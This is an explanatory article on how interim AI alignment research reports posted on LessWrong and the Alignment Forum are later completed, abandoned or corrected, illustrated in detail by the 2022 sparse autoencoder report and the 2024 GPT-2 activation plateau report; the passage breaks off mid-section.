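# What Becomes of Interim Alignment Research Reports: Completion, Abandonment and Correction

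## What an interim research report is and what can become of it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Its researchers publish in journals, at conferences and on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where some post results before the work is finished. In July 2024, Stefan's *[Interim research report] Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* described experiments from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on the small language model GPT-2. He changed the numbers inside the model and measured how far its output moved. The output moved very little until the change reached a certain size. That size was smaller when he shifted the model towards its state on some other text than when he shifted it in a random direction.

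Stefan called the post part report and part proposal. He asked readers for comments, especially about mistakes and trivial explanations, and announced three more months of work with a team from LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme. The team would repeat the tests on the output of sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal states into parts. It would also investigate whether these parts come in simple and compound kinds, and whether searching for the most sensitive directions could find better parts.

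An interim research report is a public post of results that its authors describe as preliminary, incomplete or in progress. Only that description matters, so a long, careful post with dozens of plots can be an interim report, and a hasty one presented as final is not. Many interim reports also promise further work, sometimes as definitely as Stefan, who named a partner and a time period, and sometimes as loosely as "we'll probably continue". A reader can return to such a promise years later and check what happened. No full count of interim reports and their outcomes seems to exist, so the evidence consists of individual histories and a few partial counts.

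### Labels, and reasons for posting early

Authors choose their own labels. The bracketed tag "Interim research report" also begins the title of Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 post from an AI company. Other tags appear in LessWrong's *MATS Program*, the forum's index of posts connected with MATS, a mentored research fellowship in AI safety. They include a "Research log" from July 2024, a "Research Note" and a "project summary for feedback" from July 2025, and a "Research update" from July 2026. Elsewhere on the forum, authors have written "Progress Update", "Preliminary Progress" or, before a claimed finding, "tentatively". A remark in the opening lines that the work is in progress serves the same purpose as a tag.

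The labels are a weak guide to how finished a piece is. A research note may hold a complete small study, and an untagged post may be a first draft of something larger. The MATS index lists the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* from July 2025 and a post tagged "Paper", *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, from November of that year. Judging by the titles, the paper is a successor to the note (a later paper or post that continues its work), though the label "research note" gave no sign that one would follow.

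Authors give fairly practical reasons for posting early. Conjecture wanted other groups to learn quickly that a very simple method had worked on artificial data, so that they could start applying it in parallel. The team also wanted early feedback, and it left out its code to reduce the effort of publishing interim results. Stefan invited anyone working on something similar to get in touch. He also asked for reasons why the direction might be less promising than he thought, which are most useful before the three months of work begin.

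The Alignment Forum's norms favour sharing interim work. *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the forum's guide for users, says that anything a researcher would mention to a colleague in the lab or at a workshop is welcome.

Training programmes probably add a reason that authors rarely state, which is the calendar. MATS describes its main programme as a full-time research fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks, after which fellows may apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. In recent cohorts about 80% of those who applied got one. Twelve weeks is a short time in which to learn a subject, run experiments and write a paper. A fellow who has results but no paper at the end can post what there is, and whether more follows may then depend on an extension, a new job or a co-author's spare time. (Older posts call the programme SERI MATS, and its full name has changed too, which matters to anyone searching for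 them.)

Early posting also has a drawback. Critics at the time objected to Conjecture's habit of publishing quick and rough results. One of the 2022 report's authors later defended the habit but regretted including a tentative figure in the post, because many readers took it more seriously than they should have, given its caveats.

### Two scales of outcomes

Whether a project reached its end and whether its first claims held up are separate matters, and it helps to record them separately.

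| Scale | Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Finished by the authors | The authors publish a paper or full write-up of the work they announced |
| Completion | Finished by others | Other people take up the work and publish it |
| Completion | Continued with a changed question | A successor exists, but it asks something other than what the authors announced |
| Completion | Announced stop | The authors say publicly that they have ended the project |
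| Completion | Silent abandonment | The authors announced more work, and a search finds neither a successor nor a notice of an end |
| Correction | None | Nobody has publicly changed or qualified the claims |
| Correction | Update note | The authors add a remark to the existing post that changes or qualifies it |
| Correction | Correcting follow-up | The authors revise the claims in a later post or paper |
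| Correction | Correction by others | Other people publish evidence against the claims |
| Correction | Retraction | The authors or the publisher state that readers should no longer rely on the result |

"Silent abandonment" means only that a search found no continuation of the work. The work may have continued under another title, inside a company, or as a thesis chapter, and a single link can be enough to change the label. "None" on the correction scale covers both claims that were right and needed no correction and claims that were wrong but that nobody checked. A wrong claim in a report with few readers can easily go unchecked for good.

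A project can also have several outcomes at once. Its authors may move on to a revised question while other people finish the original one. They may publish a correcting follow-up and add an update note to the old post, as Stefan did in September 2024, when later work had made him less confident in one of his two results. This is much better for readers than a follow-up alone, because someone who follows a link to the old post will see the note but has no particular reason to look for a newer paper.

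An invented example shows how much a project's positions on the scales can differ. Suppose a team reports a method that uses a model's internal numbers to tell whether a sentence is true, is right nine times in ten, and will be described in a forthcoming paper. The paper appears eight months later with the same figure. A year after that, an outsider notices that the true sentences in the test set were on average longer than the false ones, and that the method had been measuring length. The team has finished the project, but its result is wrong and the correction came from someone else.

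Suppose a second team reports that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions change when someone reorders the options. The team promises to test larger models, but the fellowship ends, the members take jobs, and they publish nothing more. Over the next two years, three groups that never saw the post find the same effect in their own models. Their papers did not carry on the team's work, so they are not successors, and the entry is silent abandonment with no correction even though the result is right.

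Knowing whether an interim report became a full paper is still useful, because a team that writes one usually has to rerun its experiments, release more detail and answer co-authors or reviewers. Each of these steps can catch an error, but errors can still get through, as the first team's case shows.

### How the forums and arXiv store and change texts

The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 and runs it on the same code and database as LessWrong. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, the software automatically copies every Alignment Forum post to LessWrong. Alignment Forum members can also promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum, which had only 50 to 100 members in 2021. Non-members can submit a post for review and should get a decision within three days. During the review, the post is public on LessWrong, where its author can keep editing it.

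This review differs from journal peer review. The reviewers decide whether a post suits the forum, and the guide mentions no check of data or code. The forum relies on immediate publication, readers' votes and comments instead of referees. A post's presence on the Alignment Forum therefore shows that someone with standing in the field found it worth reading, but is little evidence that the result is correct.

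Authors on both sites can change a post after publication. They decide whether to add an update note, where to put it and whether to date it. The note is often just a line that begins with "Edit". LessWrong stores revisions, but a visitor sees the current text first. The date at the top can also mislead, because a post that its author turns back into a draft and then republishes carries the date of republication, according to LessWrong's *Guide to the LessWrong Editor*.

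Under the rules in the *LessWrong FAQ*, authors with enough karma (points from other users' votes) can delete comments on their own posts, and can even delete a whole thread without leaving a public trace. The threshold is 50 points for posts in the author's personal section and 2,000 for posts on the front page. Moderators can also edit posts, though they mostly do so to repair formatting. Because authors can delete comments, an empty comment section is poor evidence that nobody objected, though none of this suggests that alignment researchers delete criticism.

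arXiv is a public server for preprints, which are papers that authors make public before peer review, and many successors to forum posts end up there. Its rules are stricter. As *Submission Version Availability*, one of the server's help pages, sets out, every version that has become public is a permanent part of the record and nobody may remove it. An author who changes a paper creates a new numbered version. The server shows the newest one by default and lists the older ones beneath it. There is a small exception for edits that authors make before the paper's public announcement: as explained in *To replace an article*, these get no new number.

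A paper's title and author list may change between versions, so the paper can be hard to recognise from an old citation. Readers have to select version 1 to see what the authors first claimed.

To withdraw a paper from arXiv, the author also adds a new version, which has no full text and displays a public reason (*Withdrawing an article*). Earlier versions stay readable beneath a banner that announces the withdrawal. Readers should check the reason before they treat a withdrawal as a retraction. A withdrawal for a fatal mistake in the main result counts as a retraction. But when authors merge two short papers into one long paper, arXiv's practice is to replace one and withdraw the other with a note that points to the merged text, and that withdrawal implies nothing about errors.

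### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Several of the best-documented interim reports are about interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, and they use many of the same few terms.

A language model processes text in layers. For each piece of text, a layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which Stefan used, the list has 768 entries, so one can picture each activation as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent, such as the text being in French. According to the leading theory, a feature corresponds to a direction in this space, and the further an activation reaches along that direction, the more strongly the property is present.

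If every feature needed its own dimension, GPT-2 would have room for only 768 features at that point, which seems far too few for everything a language model tracks. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is possible if the features' directions overlap slightly. On a flat sheet of paper, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles.

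The overlap causes interference, since a strong feature also registers faintly along its neighbours' directions. The scheme still works as long as only a few features are active at a time. Stefan's rough figures were 100 active features out of 20,000. Single entries of an activation no longer have a clear meaning, because each one takes part in many unrelated features. Researchers have demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, but for real language models it remains a working theory. Stefan noted exceptions, such as directions that track a word's position and do not follow the sparse pattern.

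A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes an activation x and computes a long list of coefficients c, one for each entry in a learned dictionary of directions. It sets negative coefficients to zero, and then adds up the dictionary directions in the proportions that c gives, which yields a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the dictionary and the coefficients to make this quantity small:

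‖x − x̂‖² + α · (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₙ|)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of dictionary entries, so that most coefficients are zero and each activation is reconstructed as a sum of a few entries. Researchers hope that these entries are the network's features.

Researchers have to choose the number α, which sets the balance between the two terms. If α is too high, too few entries are active to rebuild anything, and if it is too low, too many are active and the items lose their meaning. Even a good value distorts the result a little. A commenter under Conjecture's report gave the example of using a single coefficient x to reproduce the number 2, with α equal to 1. The penalty makes the answer too small, because (x − 2)² + x is lowest at x = 1.5.

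A low error also doesn't show whether the model itself uses the dictionary entries. Stefan worried that an SAE might pick out a concept merely because it is common in the SAE's training text. He tried to check this with nudging experiments, which don't depend on such a dataset. If the model computes with a direction, a push along it should change the output sooner than a push of the same size in a random direction.

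## The 2022 sparse autoencoder report, finished mostly by other people

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge wrote the interim report that Conjecture published in December 2022. A few months earlier, the AI company Anthropic had released *Toy Models of Superposition*, and the three took it as evidence that superposition probably does occur in neural networks. A sparse autoencoder was a simple candidate for finding the features in superposition, but its dictionary might rebuild activations well even if the entries had little to do with those features. Sharkey and his coauthors thought this quite possible, as did a couple of researchers they had talked to.

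Nobody can settle the question directly on a real language model, because nobody knows the model's true features. The report therefore started with artificial data whose true features were known.

### Recovering known features

They drew 512 random directions in a space with 256 dimensions and treated these as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of a few features, five on average, at random strengths between 0 and 1. Some features occurred more often than others. The authors then trained SAEs on the data with an averaged version of the usual loss:

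L = (1/h) · ‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J) · (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_J|)

Here h is the number of entries in the activation x, J is the number of directions in the dictionary D, and Dc is the reconstruction. The second term is the L1 penalty. Every dictionary direction has length 1, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller. The post's formula at first omitted the averaging, which left a reader unable to make sense of a line in the plots, and the author corrected the text. Dividing by J later turned out to be a separate mistake.

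To measure success, the authors used the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) between the G true features F and the dictionary D:

MMCS = (1/G) · Σ_g max_j cos(D_j, F_g)

The cosine is 1 for two directions that coincide, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that are opposite. Because an SAE learns its dictionary entries in no particular order, each true feature is first matched to the entry most similar to it. The similarities of these pairs are then averaged.

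Two true features in a plane, F₁ = (1, 0) and F₂ = (0, 1), illustrate how the loss and the score work. Dictionary A contains exactly these two, while dictionary B contains (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both can rebuild the input (1, 0), which is F₁ at strength 1, with zero reconstruction error. A does so with the coefficients 1 and 0, and B with about 2.86 and 2.14. The coefficients add up to 1 for A and 5 for B, so A has the lower penalty. A also has the higher MMCS, at 1 compared with 0.8 for B, because B's best match for each true feature has a cosine of 0.8.

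Suppose A also has a third entry halfway between the features, (0.71, 0.71). When both features are active at strength 1, the input is (1, 1). The two true entries need coefficients that add up to 2, whereas the new entry can rebuild the input alone with a coefficient of 1.41. If two features often occur together, an entry that merges them therefore lowers the penalty. The MMCS stays at 1 because the formula counts only the entry that best matches each feature. The authors knew that their measure missed surplus entries, at least redundant copies, and planned to look for a better one.

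The report's artificial data hardly tested what happens when features occur together. The procedure for generating the data was meant to make some features do so, but a commenter noticed that it only correlated how common the features were. Given those frequencies, each feature appeared independently of the others. The author agreed, and added that features in language models almost certainly do occur together.

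Within these limits, SAEs with α between about 0.03 and 0.3 recovered the true features almost completely. Recovery was also good when the dictionary was anywhere from one to eight times the true number of features. When α was too low, the reconstruction error was small but recovery was poor, which confirmed that a low error alone is little evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

### The language model that did not match

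The authors next trained SAEs on about 15 million activations from their own six-layer language model, which had 31 million parameters. Without a list of true features, they could not compute the MMCS, so they looked for indirect signs of a good dictionary and first tested these on the artificial data.

One sign was the appearance of dead dictionary entries, which no longer activate on any input. On artificial data these almost never appeared until the dictionary was larger than the true number of features. Another was "loss stickiness", where both parts of the loss stayed nearly flat over a certain range as α rose. Recovery was good in that range. The report also compared dictionaries of different sizes, on the reasoning that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two that closely agree have probably both found the true features.

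Robert Huben, who later joined the follow-up work, disputed the last sign in *Explaining Taking Features Out of Superposition*, a June 2023 plain-language guide to the report. In the report's plot, agreement seemed to be best at a dictionary half the correct size. He suspected that small dictionaries learn the most common features first, and so would agree with larger dictionaries despite missing half the features.

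None of the signs looked the same on the language model as on artificial data. Even the largest dictionary, with 102,400 entries, had no dead ones. The loss had no clear peaks. The average similarity between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4, so dictionaries of different sizes had mostly learned different things. The report said its authors could not tell whether they had found the right settings.

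The absence of dead entries also led to the figure that one author later regretted. If dead entries appear once a dictionary has more entries than the model has features, and none appear at 102,400 entries, then the model must have more than 102,400 features. That is over 400 for each of the 256 dimensions of its residual stream, the main channel to which all layers add their results. The report called the evidence very weak and mentioned noise in the data as another explanation.

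The report also listed possible reasons for the mismatch, including dictionaries that were too small, SAEs that had not finished training, and artificial data with too little superposition. Another was that language models have no consistent true features to find. Commenters questioned the level of superposition, since the artificial data had twice as many features as dimensions, which is a very favourable ratio. The author replied that real networks surely have much stronger interference and that this probably explained a lot of the mismatch.

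Another reader suggested running the method, as a control, on data that clearly does not contain many features, such as random points in a square, to see whether it still seemed to find some. The author said he would be curious to see the results. A related test on language models appeared just over two years later, and its results were unfavorable to the method.

The report ended fairly optimistically. It suggested that explaining the mismatch was unlikely to take a major research effort, and that it would then probably be possible to identify the true features of small language models, "insofar as they exist". It promised code with any final report.

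### A small update and two replications

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted their next update on 30 April 2023, as a link to ten slides. They called it "very small and scrappy" and explained that they had had little time for the project. *Minor sparse coding update* presented work done mainly in January and February. They had raised the number of true features in the artificial data from two to eight per dimension. They had also trained a much smaller language model, with a 16-dimensional residual stream, and studied a 64-dimensional layer.

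The plots for the two kinds of data now looked much more alike. The update suggested that the SAEs in the first report had been severely undertrained. This may well be right, but the update could not show it, because the artificial data and the language model had changed at the same time.

The authors estimated "very, very tentatively" that the 64-dimensional layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which roughly 600 were easy to label. One of them was active on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". The slides also show labels for a random sample of 31 dictionary entries, with six marked as certainly or possibly polysemantic (responding to several unrelated things) and one as possibly broken. The estimated total comes to 32 to 64 features per dimension of the residual stream, far below the first report's 400, although the models differ too much for a fair comparison.

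The slides label loss stickiness "deprecated". When a reader asked why, the author answered that there was no theoretical reason, but that the way of combining the two losses had been "pretty cursed" and that full and partial recovery were hardest to tell apart using loss stickiness. Within five months, the authors had dropped one of their three signs, revised their explanation of the main failure, and published a correcting follow-up as a separate post.

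By June 2023 the three authors had left Conjecture, and the original code was proprietary. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs rewrote it, reproduced the experiments on artificial data, and published their version on 2 June for anyone to use. Sharkey answered their questions, and Pierre Peigné of SERI MATS supplied some of the code for generating data. Cunningham and Riggs planned to continue in the weeks before the next MATS programme.

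Two weeks later, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* repeated the work from the slides on another small language model, with a 32-dimensional residual stream. It reproduced all the core results and corrected one. The first report had found that larger dictionaries need a larger α, which showed up as diagonal lines in its plots and made the right settings harder to find. The replication traced the lines to the division by J. When J doubles, the penalty on each coefficient halves, so α has to double to compensate. Without the division, the lines became vertical, and one value of α suited a wide range of dictionary sizes.

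The replication also found that the individual similarities between dictionaries fell into two groups. Some entries had a nearly identical partner in a larger dictionary, while others were about as similar to their best match as random directions would be, with cosines of around 0.3. In a dictionary of 2,048 entries, the second group was the majority, but the first group was still larger than in a dictionary of 512. A dictionary with a low average may therefore still have a stable core of entries, although the average of 0.4 in the first report could have come from a dictionary without one.

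The evidence on undertraining was mixed. Longer training made the dictionaries more similar, but so slowly that it was unclear whether they would ever fully match. The replicators thought many entries looked meaningful but had not yet compared them with anything simpler. They asked readers for a few thousand dollars to have a language model score several hundred entries.

### The finished paper

The scoring went ahead with free credits from OpenAI. After two more forum posts in July, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues released the preprint, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, in September 2023. It builds explicitly on the 2022 report and links to public code. Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, is the only one of the report's three authors on the paper, and he described himself as its supervisor. Cunningham and colleagues also presented it as a poster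 at a NeurIPS workshop.

The conference version, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), has the same title and appeared at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Anyone who searches by author name may be confused, because the author order changed and Logan Riggs is listed as Logan Smith.

The team used two public language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and mainly studied their residual streams, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. The loss no longer contained the division by J. The first main experiment measured how easy the dictionary entries were to interpret. GPT-4 read five text fragments on which an entry was strongly active and wrote a short description of what the entry responds to. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the entry's activity on ten other fragments, five on which it was strongly active and five chosen at random. The entry's score was the correlation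 between its predicted and real activity.

The team computed this score for 150 entries per method and compared the SAEs with random directions, the model's own coordinates, and two older statistical techniques, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The SAE entries were much more interpretable in the early layers, but they were about level with ICA in layer 4 and hardly better than the alternatives in the last layer. The individual scores were also modest. The paper lists the first five entries of one dictionary, which scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

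The second experiment tested whether the entries affect what the model does. In the test sentences, Alice and Bob go to a shop, Alice gives someone a snack, and the model should name Bob. The team ran the model on a sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob and recorded the coefficients. They then copied these into the run with Bob, a few entries at a time, until the output resembled that of the Vanessa run. SAE entries required fewer and smaller changes than directions from PCA, but entries from a dictionary trained without the penalty did not have this advantage. This is stronger evidence than the interpretability scores because it depends on the model's output rather than on someone's description of an entry, but it covers only one narrow task.

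Smaller case studies supported the same conclusion. In one, the team removed an entry that was active on apostrophes, and the model became less likely to continue with "s".

The paper reports that replacing the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is roughly the number of words among which the model's prediction is split at each step.) The dictionary therefore missed a good deal of what the model needs. Researchers later disputed whether such errors do more damage than random errors of the same size.

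The method also had trouble with MLP layers, the parts of a language model that process each position in the text separately. The 2022 report had studied these layers. Many of the dictionary entries for them became inactive. In a dictionary with twice as many entries as the layer had neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score.

As Cunningham and colleagues varied α, the balance between sparsity and accuracy changed smoothly, with no bend to make one setting stand out. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts, though they wanted many more experiments before drawing that conclusion. The 2022 report had relied on there being exactly one. It sought to find out which features a model has and how many, while the later paper asked whether SAE entries are easier to interpret and more useful than the alternatives. On the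 completion scale, the project therefore counts both as finished by others and as continued with a changed question.

### Anthropic's parallel work

Anthropic's own paper followed in October 2023. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a language model with a single layer and examined one dictionary of 4,096 entries in detail. They mention the "interim reports" that had investigated the approach independently, and say that Sharkey and his co-authors deserve credit for concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several options. (They also describe the Conjecture model as having one layer, when it had six.)

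Anthropic's work ran parallel to the 2022 report more than it built on it. Someone from Anthropic had commented under the report that the company was working on very similar things. Sharkey estimated that the report had brought this line of research forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. Even four months is modest for a report with such prominent follow-up work, and it suggests that others would have done the work anyway.

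Anthropic's experience supports the suspicion about undertraining. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations, over 500 times as many as the first report used, and found that more data made the entries sharper and easier to interpret. They too doubted that it is always meaningful to ask for the "correct number of features".

### Which of the first hopes survive

By early 2024 the project was complete by ordinary standards, with a peer-reviewed paper, public code and results on larger models, but this did not necessarily mean it had found the features that a language model actually uses, which was its aim. In a retrospective comment under the report, Sharkey was reasonably happy with the result but doubted that SAEs learn the network's most important directions. He thought the dictionary entries were probably too fine-grained, and noted that SAEs offer no automatic way to describe how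 features interact. He still expected SAEs to be central to interpretability for the foreseeable future, though he added that he could not foresee very far.

This looked right for about a year. In April 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic research on SAEs. Researchers also went on to train SAEs on some of the most capable models, which somewhat eased the fear that the method would be too expensive for large ones.

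Outsiders have checked the claim about artificial data most directly, and it holds for data like Conjecture's but not for artificial data in general. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built their own data with known features for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and their SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. This need not contradict the earlier result, since the data and the measure of recovery can both make a large difference. Conjecture's data was easy in at least two respects, with only twice as many features as dimensions and no features that really occurred together.

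Later work casts more doubt on what the interpretability scores show. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) compared trained language models with models that still had random parameters and so had learned nothing. The usual measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for both, across model sizes and layers. A reader had suggested a similar control experiment in 2022. One plausible explanation is that a random network's activations still reflect patterns in the real text it receives, even though it has learned none of them.

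Whatever the reason, a good score does not show that an entry is part of what the model learned. The comparison with PCA and ICA still stands, because every method was applied to the same trained model. The experiment with Alice and Bob also stands. The current version of the preprint has a more careful title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which attributes the problem to the metrics.

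Other researchers set aside the question of true features and asked whether SAEs are useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same Google DeepMind team, tried using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on labelled activations. Partly because of this result, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority. A critic objected that there had never been much reason to expect interpretability to help with this task, so the failure was weak evidence about SAEs in particular. One of the researchers replied that this experiment was not the only reason he had changed his mind.

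He also had evidence from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team tested classifiers built on SAE entries under difficult conditions and found that they did not consistently beat simpler methods. SAEs had at first seemed promising for tasks such as finding misleading patterns in a dataset, but the team got similar results without them.

The team behind this paper had posted interim results on the forum a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, it told readers that the results were now "substantially more negative". The team took back some of its early optimism when it finished the work, and did so where readers of the first post were likely to see it.

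*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also mentions studies with positive results, in which SAEs helped to remove bias from a classifier, find unwanted features in a model that predicts human preferences, and stop a model from producing a certain kind of code. Each study looked at a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour. Kantamneni and colleagues did not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. A method that is poor at classification, where labelled examples are available, can still be good for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for.

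The difficulty the first report had with its language model remains. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) observed that it is hard to measure whether an SAE has succeeded on a realistic model, because the model's features aren't known. As a substitute, they proposed choosing a task whose relevant concepts are known, building a dictionary from labelled examples of those concepts, and comparing the SAE with that dictionary. This is practical, but it only tests for features that researchers have already thought of.

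In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now prefers work it can check on concrete safety-related tasks. The 2022 hope of fully listing the features in even a small language model remains unfulfilled, and one of the groups best placed to pursue it has turned to other work.

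The 2022 report had named building models without superposition as an alternative in case SAEs failed. Anthropic tried this by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, and gave up. Bricken and colleagues found that single neurons still responded to unrelated things, because a model can predict text better with a neuron that covers several features vaguely than one that covers a single feature well. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections instead, setting most of a model's weights to zero so that each neuron had few links to others. They then cut away everything that a given task did not need. What remained often contained neurons that correspond to natural concepts, with a small number of connections that people can follow. The tasks were simple ones the researchers had designed by hand.

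## The 2024 activation plateau report, continued and corrected within months

Stefan Heimersheim continued the work in his July 2024 report on GPT-2, whereas mostly other people finished Conjecture's report. Three follow-ups appeared by the end of September. He contributed to all of them, and one took back much of what he had concluded in July. Later papers cite the July report as "Heimersheim and Mendel" because Jake Mendel advised him.

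### Two predictions about GPT-2

Stefan wanted to test the idea that a network computing with features in superposition would need some form of error correction, such as a threshold below which a faint signal has no effect. Without it, each layer could pass on the interference between features and add more, and the noise could soon drown out the real signals.

Two predictions follow. Small changes to an activation should barely affect the output, which gives a plateau around each activation. A change concentrated on a few features should also cross a threshold sooner than an equally large change spread over thousands. GPT-2's features are unknown, so Stefan substituted the difference between two real activations, which he called "poor man's feature directions". He expected such a difference to involve a couple of hundred features.

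The experiments went as follows:

1. He ran GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, on snippets of web text ten tokens long (tokens are words or pieces of words). He recorded the activation after the first layer, at the last token.
2. He chose a direction, which pointed either to the activation from an unrelated snippet or to an artificial activation made of random numbers.
3. He moved the recorded activation along this direction in small steps. In some runs he moved it in a straight line, and in others he rotated it so that its length stayed the same.
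4. After each step he let the remaining layers run and compared the result with an undisturbed run.

For the comparison he mainly used the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

KL = Σ p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) is the probability of token w in the undisturbed run, q(w) is its probability in the disturbed run, and the sum is over all possible tokens. KL is 0 if the predictions are identical. He also measured the L2 (straight-line) distance between the two runs' activations in a late layer.

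For the random numbers in step 2, Stefan drew artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Real activations do not fill their 768-dimensional space evenly, because certain entries tend to rise and fall together. Without this matching, random directions had much less effect on the output and would have been too weak a baseline.

Both predictions held. When he rotated a real activation in a random direction, the KL divergence barely changed until about 40 degrees, but it rose at once when he started from an artificial activation. Pushes towards another real activation changed the output sooner than pushes towards an artificial one, though he noted that this difference looked clearer in the example curves than in the histograms.

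A third experiment blended a real direction with two random ones, and the unblended real direction was the most sensitive. This was weak evidence of a true peak, because two random directions cover very little of a 768-dimensional space.

Stefan had asked for trivial explanations, and a commenter offered one. A model that works well should give similar answers to similar inputs, so we should expect plateaus around real activations. A random direction is also nearly at right angles to any direction the model reads information from, so moving along it should have little effect. Neither point requires superposition. The commenter saw the results mainly as a check that the measuring technique worked.

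Stefan agreed that the tests could not show whether superposition exists, but replied that the model still needs some mechanism to stay so stable. In a quick test, he had disturbed the last layer instead of the second, and the difference between real and random directions had disappeared. The difference therefore seems to arise in the layers between.

### The papers from the LASR Labs team

The LASR Labs team kept to the announced three-month schedule. Its four members and Stefan posted two papers in late September 2024, one with another co-author from Oxford.

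In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) first repeated the July comparison on 1,000 activations and recorded where the L2 distance in the last layer rose most steeply during each push. On average, this happened at a push length of about 20.6 towards real activations and 26.2 towards artificial ones. Activations at this layer typically have a length of about 56. The steepest rise came 52% of the way to a real target and 65% of the way to an artificial one.

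This confirmed the July observation on a proper sample. It did not test whether the difference between two activations is a good substitute for features, because the team also built its directions from such differences.

The paper's main question was whether activations assembled from SAE dictionary entries behave like real ones. In one method, the team replaced each active entry of a real activation with another entry that is active about equally often. Pushes towards these assembled activations took effect at about 24.8, not much sooner than pushes towards artificial ones. A second method also preserved the angles between the strongest entry and the others, and lowered the figure to 21.7. The team concluded that a real activation is more than a "bag" of dictionary entries, because the relationships between the entries also matter.

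The assembled activations did worse as starting points. Their plateaus were much weaker than those around real activations, and even the better recipe barely outperformed random numbers. In July, Stefan had predicted plateaus around activations made by adding and removing a few SAE features. The team's test was harsher because it replaced every entry. When the team passed real activations through the SAE, the reconstructions did have plateaus, so the weak plateaus were probably due more to the recipes than to the SAE's dictionary.

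In an appendix, Giglemiani and colleagues report that the KL divergence produces a flat stretch followed by a jump even for pushes at the very end of the model, where no layers remain to correct anything. Some of the plateau shape in the July plots may therefore come from the measure itself. When they switched to the L2 distance, the sudden rise remained, but the stretch before it sloped gently. Stefan's quick test of the last layer is compatible with this because it concerned the gap between two curves, not their shape.

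The other paper checked whether plateaus exist outside GPT-2. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used the OLMo and Qwen2 model families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activations A and B from two prompts and moved from one to the other in 50 small steps:

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

F is the rest of the model up to its last layer, and α runs from 0 to 1. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the typical curve was flat at both ends with a steep rise in the middle. The rise was steeper in larger models and steepened with training. In models with random parameters, the curve was nearly straight.

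That last control makes the result fairly convincing. Unlike good scores on the usual SAE measures, plateaus seem to depend on what a model has learned. The paper also avoids two weaknesses of the July report, because it doesn't use KL divergence and its main claim doesn't rely on a comparison with random directions. Janiak and colleagues had seen similar results in several other model families, though not in Gemma.

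They also suggested that the flat regions correspond to differences in meaning, but they had much less evidence for this. They compared three pairs of similar prompts with three pairs of dissimilar ones in the smallest Qwen2 model. They counted prompts ending in "call her" and "call him" as dissimilar, but "pages of" and "pages in" as similar, so the sorting is debatable. The contrast was smaller in larger Qwen2 models. The number and size of the regions remained open questions.

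On the completion scale, the authors finished the central part of the announced work. Neither paper took up the proposals to divide SAE features into simple and compound kinds or to use sensitivity to find features.

### The subtracted activation

The correction appeared a few weeks before the two team papers. On 6 September 2024, Daniel Lee posted *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Daniel, 2024), with advice from Stefan. In the summary, Lee called the baselines in the July report's second and third experiments "flawed". A baseline is the ordinary case against which researchers compare the one they are studying. At the end of October, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) released the work as a preprint under the same title.

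The problem was that each July direction was a target minus the original activation, so a push along it also removes part of the original activation.

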